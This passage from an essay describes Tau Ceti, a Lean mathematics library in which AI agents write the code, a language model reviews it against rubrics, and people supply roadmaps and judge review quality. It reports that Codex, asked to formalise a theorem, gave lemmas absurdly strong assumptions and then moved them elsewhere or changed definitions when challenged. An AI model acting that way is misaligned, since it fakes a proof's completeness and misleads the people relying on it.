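3. Automatic tests check style, docstrings and linter warnings in the changed files. A pull request may normally add at most 3,000 lines.
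4. A language model reviews the code against the rubrics and posts its verdicts, each of which is "block", "changes requested" or "approval".
5. The contributor's agent revises the code or disputes the comments, and can get an updated review.
6. A final round of tests builds the library and looks for added axioms, and then a bot merges the change.

People can open an issue to complain about the code, but they leave the repair to AI systems. The roadmaps cover subjects such as partial differential equations, knot theory, and reductive algebraic groups, the concept Buzzard had tried in February.

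Tau Ceti contributors can't submit pull requests that depend on each other. In Mathlib, the Erdős–Stone pull request depended on seven earlier ones, and a reviewer could see what the whole series was for. A Tau Ceti reviewer has to judge each pull request against what is already in the library, so the reason for wanting it must be in the roadmap.

The rubrics have eleven headings: scope, correctness, reuse, attribution, API design, generality, placement, naming, documentation, proof quality and deprecation. Mathlib's contributors would recognise all of these except attribution as things their own reviewers ask about. The rubrics are adversarial, in that they instruct the model to look for particular faults, including statements that don't express the intended mathematics, statements that are vacuously true, and "pushing around the lump in the carpet".

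That last phrase presumably refers to moving a difficulty somewhere else instead of dealing with it. In this invented example, the first two lines state that there are twin primes (primes that differ by 2) above every number, which nobody knows how to prove:

```lean
def TwinPrimesGoOn : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime

theorem exists_twin_prime_above (h : TwinPrimesGoOn) (n : ℕ) :
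    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  h n
```

The theorem contains no `sorry` and adds no axiom, so the kernel accepts it, but the hypothesis `h` assumes all the hard parts of the proof. Real cases are less obvious. In Buzzard's thread, Srinivas described an attempt to have Codex formalise a famous theorem about computers that must reach agreement when one of them may fail. Codex gave some lemmas absurdly strong assumptions. When Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed the definitions.

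Tau Ceti built a service to start reviews automatically but has switched it off for now. Contributors instead run reviews from the command line, often on their own Claude or Codex subscriptions, in an environment that ignores their personal settings. This spreads the cost, but errors can accumulate when reviews are easy to repeat. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves an unready version one time in five. If the errors are independent, a contributor who keeps asking has a 67% chance of getting an approval within five rounds. Wrong objections also add up. If a merge needs approval under all eleven rubrics, and the reviewer wrongly objects under each one 5% of the time, a good version passes on the first attempt only 57% of the time. These rates are invented, and the errors would be less independent if the reviewer read the earlier comments.

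The project has prototypes for measuring the quality of reviews. Human and AI judges compare alternative reviews so that the developers can find out whether a different model or a reworded rubric produces better ones. The preference model used for pairs of pull requests would also apply to pairs of reviews. *TauCetiProject*, Tau Ceti's list of its repositories, includes an archive of AI reviews and evaluation data, but neither description gives results. A judge's preference would show only that a review looks better, so it would be worth checking whether the preferred reviews find more of the faults that agents later have to repair.

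Other libraries have already copied this arrangement. Reservoir's *TauCeti* entry lists one such library, Epsilon Eridani, which builds on PhysLib and Tau Ceti and also has people write the roadmaps and rubrics and leave the rest to AI.

### Following Mathlib without adding to it

Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib and always defers to its design decisions. A program checks every hour for a suitable recent version of Mathlib, and agents repair whatever the update breaks. If Mathlib adds its own version of something Tau Ceti already has, contributors can label the work of switching to Mathlib's. The organisers explain that Mathlib's decisions come from years of expert experience, and they expect Tau Ceti to keep adapting as those decisions change.

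Tau Ceti's organisers have also promised not to push its material into Mathlib, though Mathlib contributors may take and rework whatever they like. The promise protects Mathlib's reviewers, many of whom won't review work without a human author. It also fits the organisers' decision to leave curation to libraries like Mathlib.

Tau Ceti's organisers don't think that formalising standard material first spoils it for people who want to do it better later. Chris Birkbeck had worried in the "sloplib" thread that it would, because nobody gets much credit for improving what a machine has already done. The organisers make an exception for students, offering to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project. This rule has nothing to do with the quality of the code.

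### Putting taste into words

A merge into Tau Ceti shows that a model applied the rubrics and found no serious problems. Human preferences are recorded in the roadmaps, the rubrics, the issues that people open and the comparisons of reviews. This has advantages for someone studying taste. Roadmaps record which mathematics people want, which Mathlib's merge rates can't show because contributors choose what to submit. A change to a rubric is a dated, public statement of a preference that applies to every later contribution, whereas at Mathlib one might have to infer the same preference from hundreds of revisions.

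However, written rules are incomplete. "Not overgolfing" sets no threshold for a model to apply, and Spangher and colleagues found that stated criteria miss part of what mathematicians prefer, though they had no reliable figure for Mathlib. When Mathlib's reviewers disagree about a definition, their discussion shows where the standard is unsettled. A rubric replaces such disagreements with a single standard, so readers cannot see them unless its writers kept a record of their argument.

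Vague rules work better than one might expect because the model applying them has already learned something about good code, probably in part from Mathlib. So the standard that Tau Ceti applies under "generality" depends on the model as well as the wording of the rule, and replacing the model may change the standard even if the wording stays the same. A record of these reviews is hard to interpret without the name of the model that wrote each one.

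Deferring to Mathlib fills some of the gaps. Tau Ceti's organisers don't have to explain why the third version of the fraction field is better than the first two, because their library uses it. This works only while people keep arguing about definitions at Mathlib, and it helps least in areas Mathlib hasn't covered.

Tau Ceti's rule about upstream contributions could eventually show what its rubrics miss. When someone adapts part of Tau Ceti for Mathlib, there will be one version that a model approved under written criteria and another that people accepted after discussion. Some of the changes will concern naming or a Lean update, but if reviewers keep asking for a change that no rubric mentions, Tau Ceti's organisers can try to write it down as a criterion and see whether the next model applies it as they intended.
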